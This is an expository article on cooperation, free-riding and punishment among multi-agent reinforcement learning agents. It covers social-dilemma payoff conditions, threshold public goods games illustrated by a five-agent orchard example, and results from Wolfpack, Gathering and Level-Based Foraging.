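# Tasks that need several learning agents: cooperation, free-riding and punishment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

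## Learning agents, joint tasks and social dilemmas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and adjusts its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. Much of the research uses small simulated worlds, often grids seen from above, in which agents gather food, hunt, or look after a shared resource. Some of these worlds have a coordination requirement, a rule that a task succeeds, or earns a larger reward, only if several agents act together. For example, two hunters may have to close in on the same animal, or two agents may have to hold down separate levers to open a door. Even with such a rule, whether the agents learn to cooperate depends on how rewards are distributed and on what the other agents are learning at the same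 time.

### One learner

In the basic reinforcement learning loop described by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent observes the state of the environment at each time step, for instance its own position and the location of food, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent isn't told which action is right, so it has to learn by trial and error, balancing exploring new actions against repeating those that have worked so far.

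The usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can read γ as the chance that the game goes on after each step, or as a weight that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. This matters for joint tasks, because finding a partner, or waiting for one, takes steps that earn nothing.

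In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward r it just received plus the value of the best action in the new state s′, discounted by γ. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random.

### Several learners at once

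The single-agent model cannot represent a second learner because it assumes a stationary environment, one whose behaviour stays the same over time. Littman pointed out this assumption in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) and proposed the Markov game instead. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each of N agents, a set of actions and a reward function. All the agents act at once, and the current state and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game with one agent is the ordinary single-agent model, and one with a single state is a matrix game, a table of payoffs for one simultaneous choice. Littman's experiments covered only two opponents with exactly opposed rewards, which rules out cooperation, but the general definition allows any mixture of common and conflicting interests.

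The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent improves its own policy from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. But the other agents are learning too, so the environment changes. Suppose an agent approaches a large animal early in training and gets nothing because its partner is still moving at random. The agent lowers its estimate of that action's value. Thousands of episodes later, the partner has learned to approach the animal, and the estimate is out of date even though the rules have not changed. The proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume a fixed environment, so they do not apply here. Littman warned that two Q-learners trained together tend to settle too early on policies that suit each other's current ones, though the pair in his own soccer game did surprisingly well.

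Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use independent learners even though each agent's environment changes as the others learn. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because they want to know what social effects a given learning rule produces, and real learners also face others who change. That seems a fair defence for descriptive work, but it leaves every bad result ambiguous, since agents that fail to cooperate may be responding correctly to their incentives or may have failed to learn.

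The designer also has to decide whether to reward agents individually or as a team. An individual reward depends on what the agent itself obtains, while a team reward gives every agent in the group the same amount. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with football. Players who care only about winning will pass whenever a pass helps the team. If each player also gets a bonus for scoring, a player may shoot when a pass would have been better. A team reward removes this conflict, but it does not show which agent earned it. An individual reward is easier to learn from, but it makes social dilemmas possible.

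### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a situation in which what is best for each agent conflicts with what is best for all. The two-player version needs four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the payoff to each when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S (the "sucker" payoff) and the defector gets T (the "temptation"). Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

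1. R > P: both do better by cooperating than by defecting.
2. R > S: cooperating together is better than cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The last condition supplies the reason to defect. Greed means that a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fear means that a player who cooperates with a defector ends up worse off than by defecting too. Both words stand for differences between payoffs and, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* stresses, imply nothing about emotions. Three classic games, with the numbers that Leibo and colleagues use, cover the possible combinations:

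| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can take a stag together, or either can hunt hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without a partner goes hungry. Hunting hare is worth 3 if the other hunter is after the stag, but only 1 if both hunt hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt* that a hare hunter whose partner is after the stag has no competition for the hares.

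The better choice can depend on q, the probability that the partner cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating brings an average payoff of 4q and defecting brings 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. If the partner cooperates one time in ten, defecting is better, by 1.2 to 0.4. If the partner cooperates nine times in ten, cooperating is better, by 3.6 to 2.8. In Chicken, the averages are swapped, with 1 + 2q for cooperating and 4q for defecting, so defecting is better only when q is above 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating whatever q is.

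For independent learners, q changes during training. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation can go from the worse choice to the better one as a partner learns to cooperate, so anything that makes partners more reliable should help. In Chicken, however, greater reliability makes a partner more tempting to exploit.

### From single choices to whole policies

Cooperating is a single action in a matrix game, but in a Markov game an agent can only step, turn, wait or fire a beam, and none of these actions is cooperative in itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy, and one that comes in degrees. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection, whose long-run payoffs against each other satisfy the four conditions above from at least one starting state.

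A researcher sorts policies into the two sets by setting thresholds on a measurable behaviour. Policies between the thresholds belong to neither set. In Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, the behaviour is how often an agent fires. In practice, Leibo and colleagues obtained the sets by training agents under conditions that produced peaceful or aggressive play. They then drew a policy for each side, let the two play an episode, entered the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, and repeated this until the averages settled. These averages form an empirical payoff matrix, which estimates R, S, T and P for the game as these policies play it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a "meta-game", in which the moves are whole policies and the payoffs come from simulation.

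The matrix depends on which policies were used to build it, and it leaves out how hard each policy was to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack, a hunting game for two "wolves", can both yield a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the defecting policy is harder to learn in Gathering, while the cooperative policy is harder to learn in Wolfpack. Learners can therefore end up behaving differently in two games with the same matrix.

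A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead plot two curves that show what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of others who cooperate. In a social dilemma, a player must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when it cooperates while the others defect. Fear now means that defectors earn more than cooperators when few players cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, still use this definition for teams of language models.

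Hughes and colleagues applied it to two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them on the trees. To measure the payoffs, they forced the behaviour they wanted to compare. In Cleanup, they made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking where apples were sparse. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) notes that in Cleanup the cleaners make a sacrifice that benefits everybody, while in Harvest every agent faces the same temptation and has to hold back. Tasks with a coordination requirement resemble Cleanup in that somebody must act, but differ from it when one willing agent is not enough.

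### Reading the outcome from behaviour

Four outcomes recur in such tasks: joint action, coordination failure, free-riding and punishment. Researchers have to identify them from records of where each agent was, who did the work and who collected the reward. Group totals aren't enough, because a low total can occur either when all the agents stay away or when they leave the work to one contributor. Group-level metrics are still useful for comparing groups. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies four social metrics to Gathering and Cleanup, including one based on how late in an episode agents still collect rewards.

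Joint action, in which a task succeeds when enough agents take part at the same time, is the easiest to see. In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues count the wolves close to the prey at each capture. Two wolves may be close by accident, so a better sign is a wolf that reaches the prey first and waits for the other. Waiting makes little sense unless the wolf's policy takes account of a partner.

In a coordination failure, all the agents would gain from acting together, but too few do, because each has learned from experience to expect little reward from joining in while the others stay out. Participation is low across the group, and rewards are low and roughly equal. An incapable agent would produce much the same pattern, and a greedy one might too. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs to pair the agent with partners that reliably cooperate and let it keep learning. If it then earns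 more by joining than by staying out, and learns to join, the earlier failure was one of coordination.

Agents free-ride when they benefit from a joint effort without doing their share of the work. Guo and colleagues ran a version of Cleanup with teams of five copies of the same language model, and found that the cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. This suggests free-riding but doesn't prove it, because agents in that game can also divide the work sensibly by specialising in different cleaning tools. Their test with five different models in one team gives stronger evidence, because one cooperative agent was able to keep the apples growing but reduced its own return by doing so.

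Punishment is an action that lowers another agent's reward or removes that agent from play for a time, often at some loss to the punisher. Many of these worlds give agents a beam for this purpose. In Gathering, two hits remove a rival for a while, and in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup and Harvest, a hit fines the target. The number of shots alone does not show that agents are enforcing a norm, because an agent in Gathering can also shoot its rival to have all the apples to itself. To count as punishment that supports cooperation, the shots should mainly hit agents that have failed to contribute, and soon after the failure.

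### Strict requirements and group bonuses

Coordination requirements come in two forms, and results for one need not hold for the other. Under a strict requirement, too few agents achieve nothing. For example, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets S = 0, and a lone agent cannot open a door with two levers that it cannot hold by itself. Under a group bonus, one agent can succeed but several earn more. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can catch the prey for a smaller reward, but if both wolves are within a set distance at the moment of capture, each receives a larger one.

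The difference affects learning from the first episode. Under a strict requirement, an agent that tries alone gets the same reward as one that does nothing, so the agents have nothing to learn from until they happen to act together. If each of two exploring agents stands at its lever one step in twenty, independently of the other, both do so one step in 400. Under a group bonus, an agent can first learn to catch the prey alone and later learn that hunting together earns more. But it may also keep hunting alone, because that already earns a reward.

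The opportunities for free-riding also differ. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes rational agents in public goods dilemmas, such as Cleanup, as always tempted to free-ride. A task that requires every agent present removes this temptation because it fails if any agent stays away, but the temptation can return if the task needs only some of them. Under a group bonus, the opportunity to free-ride depends on the details of the reward rule. In Wolfpack, a wolf that is near enough to the prey receives the same reward as the wolf that touches it, so the count of wolves at a capture may include one that did very little of the hunting.

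## How the number of agents needed changes the incentives

When a task strictly requires a minimum number of agents, whether an agent gains by joining depends on that number and on how many others are likely to join. The M-of-N game is the simplest model of this. Each of N agents decides whether to take part without seeing the others' choices. If at least M take part, the task succeeds and all N agents gain b, including those who stayed out. Each participant loses c, which is smaller than b, whether or not the task succeeds. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) introduced the game to study voluntary contributions to a public good, which everyone can enjoy once it exists. Later work often calls it a threshold public goods game, with M as the threshold.

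### When joining pays

An agent's decision changes the outcome only when exactly M − 1 of the others take part. The agent is then pivotal, because joining makes the task succeed, and it gains b − c by doing so. If fewer than M − 1 of the others take part, the task fails even with the agent's help, and if M or more take part, it succeeds without the agent. In both cases, joining wastes c.

So joining always costs c and brings b only when the agent is pivotal. Suppose each of the others takes part with probability p, independently. Any particular set of M − 1 participants and N − M absentees then has probability pᴹ⁻¹(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴹ, and there are C(N − 1, M − 1) ways to choose such a set. Joining pays when

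b × C(N − 1, M − 1) × pᴹ⁻¹(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴹ > c.

An agent is indifferent between joining and staying away at any value of p where the two sides are equal. This balance point is stable if joining is the better choice just below it and the worse choice just above it, because participation then returns to the point after a small disturbance. It is a tipping point if joining is better only above it, because participation then keeps moving in the direction of the disturbance.

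Most of the theory comes from evolutionary models, in which a strategy spreads through a large population if it earns more than the alternative. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) points out that the same condition applies to an individual that gradually adjusts its own probability of joining. Such an individual is closer to a learning agent.

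### Five agents beside an orchard

Suppose five agents live beside an orchard that intruders raid. If enough of them stand guard, the apples survive and every agent gets a reward of b = 10, including those that didn't guard. Guarding takes time, which reduces an agent's reward by c = 1. An agent is pivotal if the apples survive only when it guards, so guarding raises its expected reward when the chance of being pivotal is above c/b = 0.1.

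If one guard is enough, the game is a volunteer's dilemma. An agent is pivotal only when all four others stay away, which has probability (1 − p)⁴. This probability is 0.1 at p ≈ 0.44, where guarding and staying away are equally good. When p is lower, the orchard is unguarded often enough that an agent gains by volunteering. When p is higher, staying away is better because another agent will probably guard the orchard. Participation therefore moves towards this stable point from any starting level between 0 and 1.

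If three guards are needed, an agent's chance of being pivotal is 6p²(1 − p)². This chance is low when few others guard, because the effort will fail regardless, and when nearly all do, because it will succeed anyway. It equals 0.1 at a tipping point where p is about 0.15 and at a stable level where p is about 0.85.

If all five agents are needed, the game is a many-player Stag Hunt. An agent is pivotal only when all four others guard, which happens with probability p⁴. This probability equals 0.1 at p ≈ 0.56, a tipping point above which the only stable outcome is full participation.

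The table gives all five cases. The last column lists the pure equilibria, in which each agent either definitely guards or definitely doesn't, and no agent would gain by changing its choice while the others kept theirs.

| Guards needed (M) | Tipping point | Stable participation above it | Starting from p = 0.5 | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.44 | falls to 0.44 | exactly one guard |
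| 2 | 0.03 | 0.67 | rises to 0.67 | nobody, or exactly two |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | rises to 0.85 | nobody, or exactly three |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.97 | rises to 0.97 | nobody, or exactly four |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1 | falls to 0 | nobody, or all five |

If five agents each start by guarding half the time and three guards are needed, an agent is pivotal with probability 0.375. Guarding then adds 3.75 to its reward on average and subtracts 1, so agents guard more often. If all five are needed, the probability is only 0.0625, and guarding adds 0.625 on average while still subtracting 1. Agents guard less often, which lowers the average gain from guarding further, until nobody guards.

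But once all five agents are guarding, they have more reason to continue if all five are needed. When the other four are guarding, an agent gets 9 if it joins them and nothing if it stays away. With M = 3, it would get 10 for staying away. Requiring all five therefore removes the temptation to free-ride but makes joint action harder to start. In the terms used for the two-player games, M = 1 has only greed, M = 5 has only fear and M = 3 has both. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has both, but M = 3 can still sustain cooperation because one agent's choice sometimes decides whether enough agents take part.

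A starting level of 0.5 is high for a simulated world. An untrained agent choosing between two buttons might press the right one half the time, but guarding an orchard on a grid may require walking to the right place and staying there. At p = 0.1, guarding brings only about 0.49 with M = 3, so guarding would collapse even in that group. Different payoffs would move the tipping point, but its existence doesn't depend on these particular values. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* uses a more general version, for thresholds above one and below the group size. It requires only that taking part in a failed effort is the worst outcome, that participants in a successful effort do better than non-participants in a failed one, and that non-participants also gain from success. Under these conditions, cooperators can persist once they are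 common but cannot spread when there are very few of them.

Even the stable level of participation is lower than what would be best for the group. With M = 3, if all the agents use the same probability, their average reward is highest at p ≈ 0.94, because one more guard, when one more is needed, saves the apples of all five agents. Participation stops at 0.85 because each agent weighs only its own 10 against the reward it gives up by guarding. Peña and Nöldeke (2023) prove in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* that inefficient equilibria always have too little cooperation in the broad class of games they call cooperative dilemmas.

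### Three guards and two free-riders

So far all the agents have had the same probability of guarding. Independent learners have separate policies, and with M = 3 these should tend to diverge. If all five guard with probability 0.85 and one of them, by chance, starts guarding all the time, each of the other four is less likely to be pivotal. Guarding then brings it only about 0.6, too little to be worthwhile. If one agent instead stops guarding altogether, guarding brings each of the others about 3.3, so they have reason to guard more. Small differences between agents therefore grow, and the balance at 0.85 is stable only when all the agents change their probabilities together.

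The drift can end with three guards and two free-riders. Each guard is then pivotal, since it would gain 1 but lose 10 by leaving. A free-rider that joined them would lose 1 and add nothing. The guards get 9 each and the free-riders 10, for an average of 9.4, compared with 8.9 when all five agents guard with probability 0.85. The agents can form ten different trios, and early luck may decide which one guards.

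Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, rule out such divisions by assuming that players cannot tell one another's roles apart. They note that this assumption fails when players meet repeatedly and can respond to one another's past actions, as agents in a simulated world usually can. The assumption may hold if the designer gives all five agents the same policy and nothing in their observations distinguishes them. Those agents can't settle into fixed roles, so they sometimes send too few guards and sometimes too many.

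Stable mixtures of workers and non-workers also appear in models of animal groups. *Beneficial laggards* (Boza and Számadó, 2010) models group hunting and group defence as threshold games to explain why cooperators and defectors live together among lions even though the defectors go unpunished. The model includes selection between groups as well as between individuals, so it is better evidence for stable mixtures in general than for the three-to-two split.

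Fixed roles become more valuable as the group grows. Nöldeke and Peña kept M the same, added agents, and examined the best equilibrium in which every agent takes part with the same probability. As the group grows, that probability, each agent's expected reward and the chance of success all fall. In the orchard with M = 3, the chance of success falls from about 97% with five agents to 91% with ten, and approaches 85% as the number grows without limit. Three agents with fixed roles would protect the orchard every time, regardless of the group's size. At higher costs, cooperation can disappear entirely as agents are added. In one of Nöldeke and Peña's examples, with M = 6 and a cost equal to a fifth of the benefit, groups of up to 22 can sustain some participation and larger groups can sustain none.

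Adding agents hurts cooperation even more when the task needs all of them. At the same cost and benefit, the tipping point for a Stag Hunt is 0.1 with two agents, 0.56 with five, 0.77 with ten and 0.89 with twenty. This means a pair can learn to cooperate from a start of only occasional cooperation, while a group of twenty must already cooperate reliably.

### Changing who benefits and who pays

The basic game gives the benefit to everyone and charges every participant. Real and simulated tasks often do neither. Peña and colleagues provide a quick test for such variants. One writes down the gain from joining when 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others take part, and looks at the signs. If the first non-zero entry is negative, a group in which nobody takes part will stay that way. If the last non-zero entry is positive, full participation is stable. The number of balance points between these extremes equals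 the number of sign changes, or is smaller by an even number. Here are the variants with M = 3:

| Rule | Gain from joining, by number of other guards (0 to 4) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, all guards pay | −1, −1, 9, −1, −1 | tipping point 0.15, stable at 0.85 |
| Only guards benefit | −1, −1, 9, 9, 9 | tipping point 0.14, then all guard |
| Only non-guards benefit | −1, −1, −1, −11, −11 | nobody guards |
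| Guards pay only on success | 0, 0, 9, −1, −1 | no tipping point, stable at 0.85 |
| Guards pay only on failure | −1, −1, 10, 0, 0 | tipping point 0.14, then all guard |

If only the guards eat, as when hunters share a kill among those present, free-riding earns nothing, which helps to keep a group effort going. The rule does little to start one, because a lone guard still gets nothing, so the tipping point barely moves. With M = 5 the rule has no effect, since a successful effort already includes everyone.

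If only the non-guards eat, an agent always does better by not guarding. Three guards and two eaters would get a total of 17, compared with 0 if nobody guards, but each guard would get −1 and could get 0 by leaving. The game Escape Room has this form, because the agents holding the lever cannot go through the door it opens. Guarding doesn't count as cooperation under Peña and Nöldeke's definition, which requires everyone to be better off if all cooperate than if all defect, because nobody eats if all five guard. In such a task, the agents need to take turns guarding, or the eaters need to reward the guards.

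Refunding the guards' costs after a failure has the opposite effect to excluding free-riders. It removes the tipping point, because an agent that tries and fails is no worse off than one that stays away, but it leaves the temptation to let others do the work. The stable level rises only slightly, from 0.848 to 0.849. The rise follows from Palfrey and Rosenthal's general result that, for every mixed equilibrium without a refund, there is one with a refund in which more players contribute on average. With M = 5 and a refund, an agent never loses by joining and sometimes gains, so in theory every agent should join. Learning agents might take a long time to reach that point, because at p = 0.1 an agent gains on average less than a thousandth of a point by joining, and random variation in its rewards could easily hide so small a gain.

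Partial refunds also encourage contributions. Zhang, Zhang and Cao (2015) calculated in *How insurance affects altruistic provision in threshold public goods games* that when contributors can insure themselves against a failed effort, contributions rise with the compensation. In a simulated world, an agent gets a kind of partial refund if it can see that no partners are coming and return early to eating.

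In the last row, guards get hurt only if the intruders break through. A guard then loses nothing by joining when enough others are present, so full participation is stable, but a guard who joins too few others still gets hurt. Guards therefore need some assurance that others will come. With a refund, the problem is instead giving them a reason not to leave the work to others.

### Not knowing how many are needed

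Agents may also have to decide before they know M, for example because the number of intruders varies. Suppose M is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 each day. However many others guard, exactly one value of M makes the agent pivotal, so its chance of being pivotal is always one in five. Guarding therefore brings 2 on average, regardless of p. If guarding also subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, every agent should always guard, and there is no longer a tipping point.

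At a cost of 3, however, no agent should ever guard, even though each extra guard adds an average of 10 to the group's total. If the agents knew that M was 3, participation could be stable at about 0.66 at the same cost. Uncertainty about M helps when the cost of guarding is low and hurts when it is high, because it makes the chance of being pivotal the same at every level of participation, raising it where it was low and lowering it where it was high.

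*Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds the harmful effect of uncertainty in a related game, where players contribute before they know the good's total cost. Often every equilibrium provides too little. This happens with arbitrarily little uncertainty for some cost distributions, and it always happens when there is enough uncertainty.

Agents' attitudes to risk also affect cooperation. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained independent learners in public goods games without a threshold. In some cases, the learners were unsure how much their contributions would be multiplied. Risk-averse learners cooperated much less, with or without this uncertainty. The risk in that experiment concerned the size of the return, so the result applies only indirectly to an unknown M. But a threshold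 also makes the return on joining risky, so risk aversion may well reduce cooperation there too.

### High thresholds in theory and simulation

*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) shows that needing more agents can encourage cooperation when taking part greatly reduces an agent's own reward. This is because an agent's highest possible chance of being pivotal depends on the number of agents needed, M. An agent can be almost certain to be pivotal with M = 5, if the others almost certainly guard, or with M = 1, if they almost certainly don't. With M = 3, an agent is pivotal only if exactly two of the other four guard, which happens at most 37.5% of the time, when p = 0.5.

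In the orchard, guarding can therefore persist at any cost below 10 if one guard or all five are needed. If two or four are needed, the limit is about 4.2, and if three are needed it is 3.75. At a cost of 5, raising M from three to five makes cooperation possible. De Jaegher connects this with the idea, which goes back at least to Kropotkin, that harsh conditions encourage cooperation. On this view, a bigger threat to a territory requires more defenders, which makes each defender more likely to matter.

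Even where cooperation is possible, it may be unlikely. At a cost of 5 with M = 5, the agents reach it only if their initial participation is above 0.84. De Jaegher measures likelihood by treating every starting level as equally probable. By this measure, at the original cost of 1, the chance of reaching the cooperative outcome falls as M rises, from 100% when one guard is needed to 85% with three and 44% with five. So for low-cost tasks, a higher threshold makes cooperation less likely, but more complete when it does occur.

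Simulations in which players interact only with neighbours give similar results. In *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*, the share of cooperators grows with the threshold, and defectors can die out at moderately high thresholds. When the threshold gets too close to the number of players in a neighbourhood, defectors abruptly take over. The orchard shows the same pattern from a start of 0.5, where participation rises to 0.97 as M goes from one to four and collapses at five. De Jaegher cites other spatial simulations in which cooperation is highest at intermediate thresholds, and suggests that this is where cooperators benefit most from having other cooperators nearby. This is the reverse of the result for expensive tasks in a well-mixed population. Agents on a grid also meet some partners more than others, so the well-mixed result may not describe them well.

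The way agents learn also affects the outcome. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) compares players who copy others with higher payoffs with "self-learning" players, who change their behaviour when their own payoff falls short of what they aspire to. Self-learning favours cooperation more than copying does when the threshold is close to the group size, and the reverse may hold when the threshold is low. In that model nobody gets anything if the effort fails, so a failed attempt leaves a participant no worse off than staying out would have. The orchard's rule is harsher, so the model probably makes high thresholds look more favourable to cooperation than they would be in the orchard.

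When three guards in the orchard each get a reward of 9 and two free-riders each get 10, a guard that copies the agent with the highest reward stops guarding, and everyone loses the apples. The two remaining guards now get −1 and the others 0, so copying leads them to leave too. If a self-learning guard left, its own reward would drop from 9 to 0, and it could return. Pacheco and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, found that when the whole population is not much larger than one group, selection can run opposite to the direction that large-population theory predicts. Independent learners resemble the self-learning players, since each adjusts to its own rewards. A designer who periodically replaces the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones brings the copying problem back, because the free-riders score highest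 in a group with three guards.

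## The view that needing one another is enough

The simplest view of joint tasks is that agents will cooperate if they need one another. Suppose a task fails whenever any agent stays away, and each agent gains from its success. An agent that cares only about its own reward should then learn by trial and error to take part, because it earns more when it joins the others than when it doesn't. On this view, the designer doesn't need to make the agents value one another's rewards, bind them by contracts or give them a way to punish.

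The argument works best when the task needs every agent present, because nobody can then free-ride. Its weak point is getting cooperation started. In the orchard that needs all five guards, the tipping point is 0.56, but this depends on how much an agent loses when an attempt fails. Reducing that amount from 1 to 0.1 lowers the tipping point to 0.32, and reducing it to zero removes the tipping point. If agents have nothing better to do, they lose nothing by trying, so self-interest should lead them to cooperate from almost any starting point.

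### Hunting together in Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues found that self-interested agents learned to hunt together in Wolfpack. A wolf that captures the prey alone earns r_lone, but if both wolves are within the capture radius, each earns a larger reward, r_team. The larger reward is meant to reflect that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

Each wolf learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from an image of the surrounding grid. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% during training. A wolf received no reward merely because its partner succeeded.

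The experiment varied the capture radius and the ratio of r_team to r_lone. Cooperation, measured as the average number of wolves inside the radius at each capture, rose with both. Some wolves learned to find each other and then hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

The bonus result is better evidence of cooperation than the radius result. A wider radius includes wolves further away, so the average could rise even if neither wolf changed its behaviour. A larger bonus doesn't affect the count directly, so the wolves must have changed how they hunt.

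The bonus has to make up for the extra time that hunting together takes. Suppose a lone wolf needs 50 steps to capture prey, a pair needs 80, and new prey appears after each capture. Ignoring discounting, a wolf then gets more reward per step by hunting with a partner only if r_team is more than 1.6 times r_lone. A wider radius also favors hunting together, because the second wolf doesn't have to come as close.

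### Fighting over apples in Gathering

In Gathering, by contrast, neither agent needs the other. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. Hitting a rival with the beam earns nothing directly, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself for a while.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of play. They measured aggression by how often the two agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always led them to fire more.

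*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar contrast in a system built for hundreds of agents or more. Predators learned to surround prey with the help of nearby teammates, while food gatherers rushed to eat and tried to kill any rival that came close. This evidence is weaker because the paper gives no measurements of either behaviour and the agents shared one neural network instead of learning independently.

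Self-interest alone therefore doesn't make agents peaceful. Agents with the same learning rule hunted in pairs when they benefited from a partner and fought when the other agent was only a competitor, as the argument from mutual need predicts.

### The same payoffs but different skills

The two games look more alike in their empirical payoff matrices, since both can yield a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, most of the settings that produced a social dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed is one motive for aggression, because an aggressive agent gains by removing a peaceful one. Fear is another, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns removing each other and each gets some.

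Leibo and colleagues then varied the agents' discount factor, memory (100,000 or 1,000,000 past steps) and neural network size. The standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units each.

| Change in the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | more aggression | more lone captures |
| Larger memory of past steps | less aggression | fewer lone captures |
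| Larger neural network | more aggression | fewer lone captures |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because a different behaviour is hard to learn in each. In Gathering, aggression is harder because the agent has to aim at a moving rival that a peaceful gatherer can largely ignore. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a hunter has to adjust to its partner's position, which a lone hunter can ignore. Larger networks made the harder behaviour easier to learn. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering however scarce the apples were.

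A larger memory gives an agent more experience of the other's behaviour. In Gathering this helps it dodge the beam more than it helps it aim, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate. The effect of the discount factor is harder to explain. Patient gatherers are more aggressive, which makes sense because removing a rival brings more reward only later. But patient wolves made more captures alone, even though one would expect them to be better at waiting for a partner. Leibo and colleagues do not explain this result.

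The two games do not always share a payoff matrix. Depending on the bonus and the radius, Wolfpack produced Chicken, Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison of network sizes covered a range of bonuses, so it did not hold the matrix fixed. Still, the payoffs alone give no reason to expect larger networks to have opposite effects in the two games.

The network result gives some support to the argument from mutual need, since it suggests that better learners will cooperate more when cooperation is the harder skill. But Wolfpack gives a bonus for hunting as a group without requiring it, so it doesn't test the strict form of the argument. The experiment shows that individual rewards can teach agents to hunt together if the group bonus is large enough.

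### Food that one agent cannot lift

Level-Based Foraging allows a stricter test. Agents move around a grid containing food items, and each agent and item has a whole-number level. To collect an item, agents must stand next to it and choose the "load" action in the same step, and their levels must add up to at least the item's level. In the ordinary game, some items may need several agents, while a single agent can collect others.

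Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used individual rewards. Each agent that helps to load an item receives

(food level × agent's level) ÷ (total level of all food × total level of the loading agents).

Suppose agents of levels 1 and 2 face two items of level 3. Loading each item takes both agents. For each item, the weaker agent gets 1/6 and the stronger one 1/3, so their rewards add up to 1 if they clear the grid. An agent that stays away gets nothing.

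In the forced version of the game, Christianos and colleagues set the level of every item to the sum of all the agents' levels. Each agent then receives a fixed share of every item, in this example one third and two thirds, so whatever maximises one agent's reward also maximises the other's and the total. Individual and team rewards therefore create nearly the same incentives in this version. They create different incentives when some agents can stay away, as when predators share the reward for a catch that only some of them made.

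In the forced version, agents also lose little by trying to cooperate, because there is no food they could collect alone and the reward rule doesn't penalize a failed attempt to load food. If needing one another is ever enough to produce cooperation, it should be enough here.

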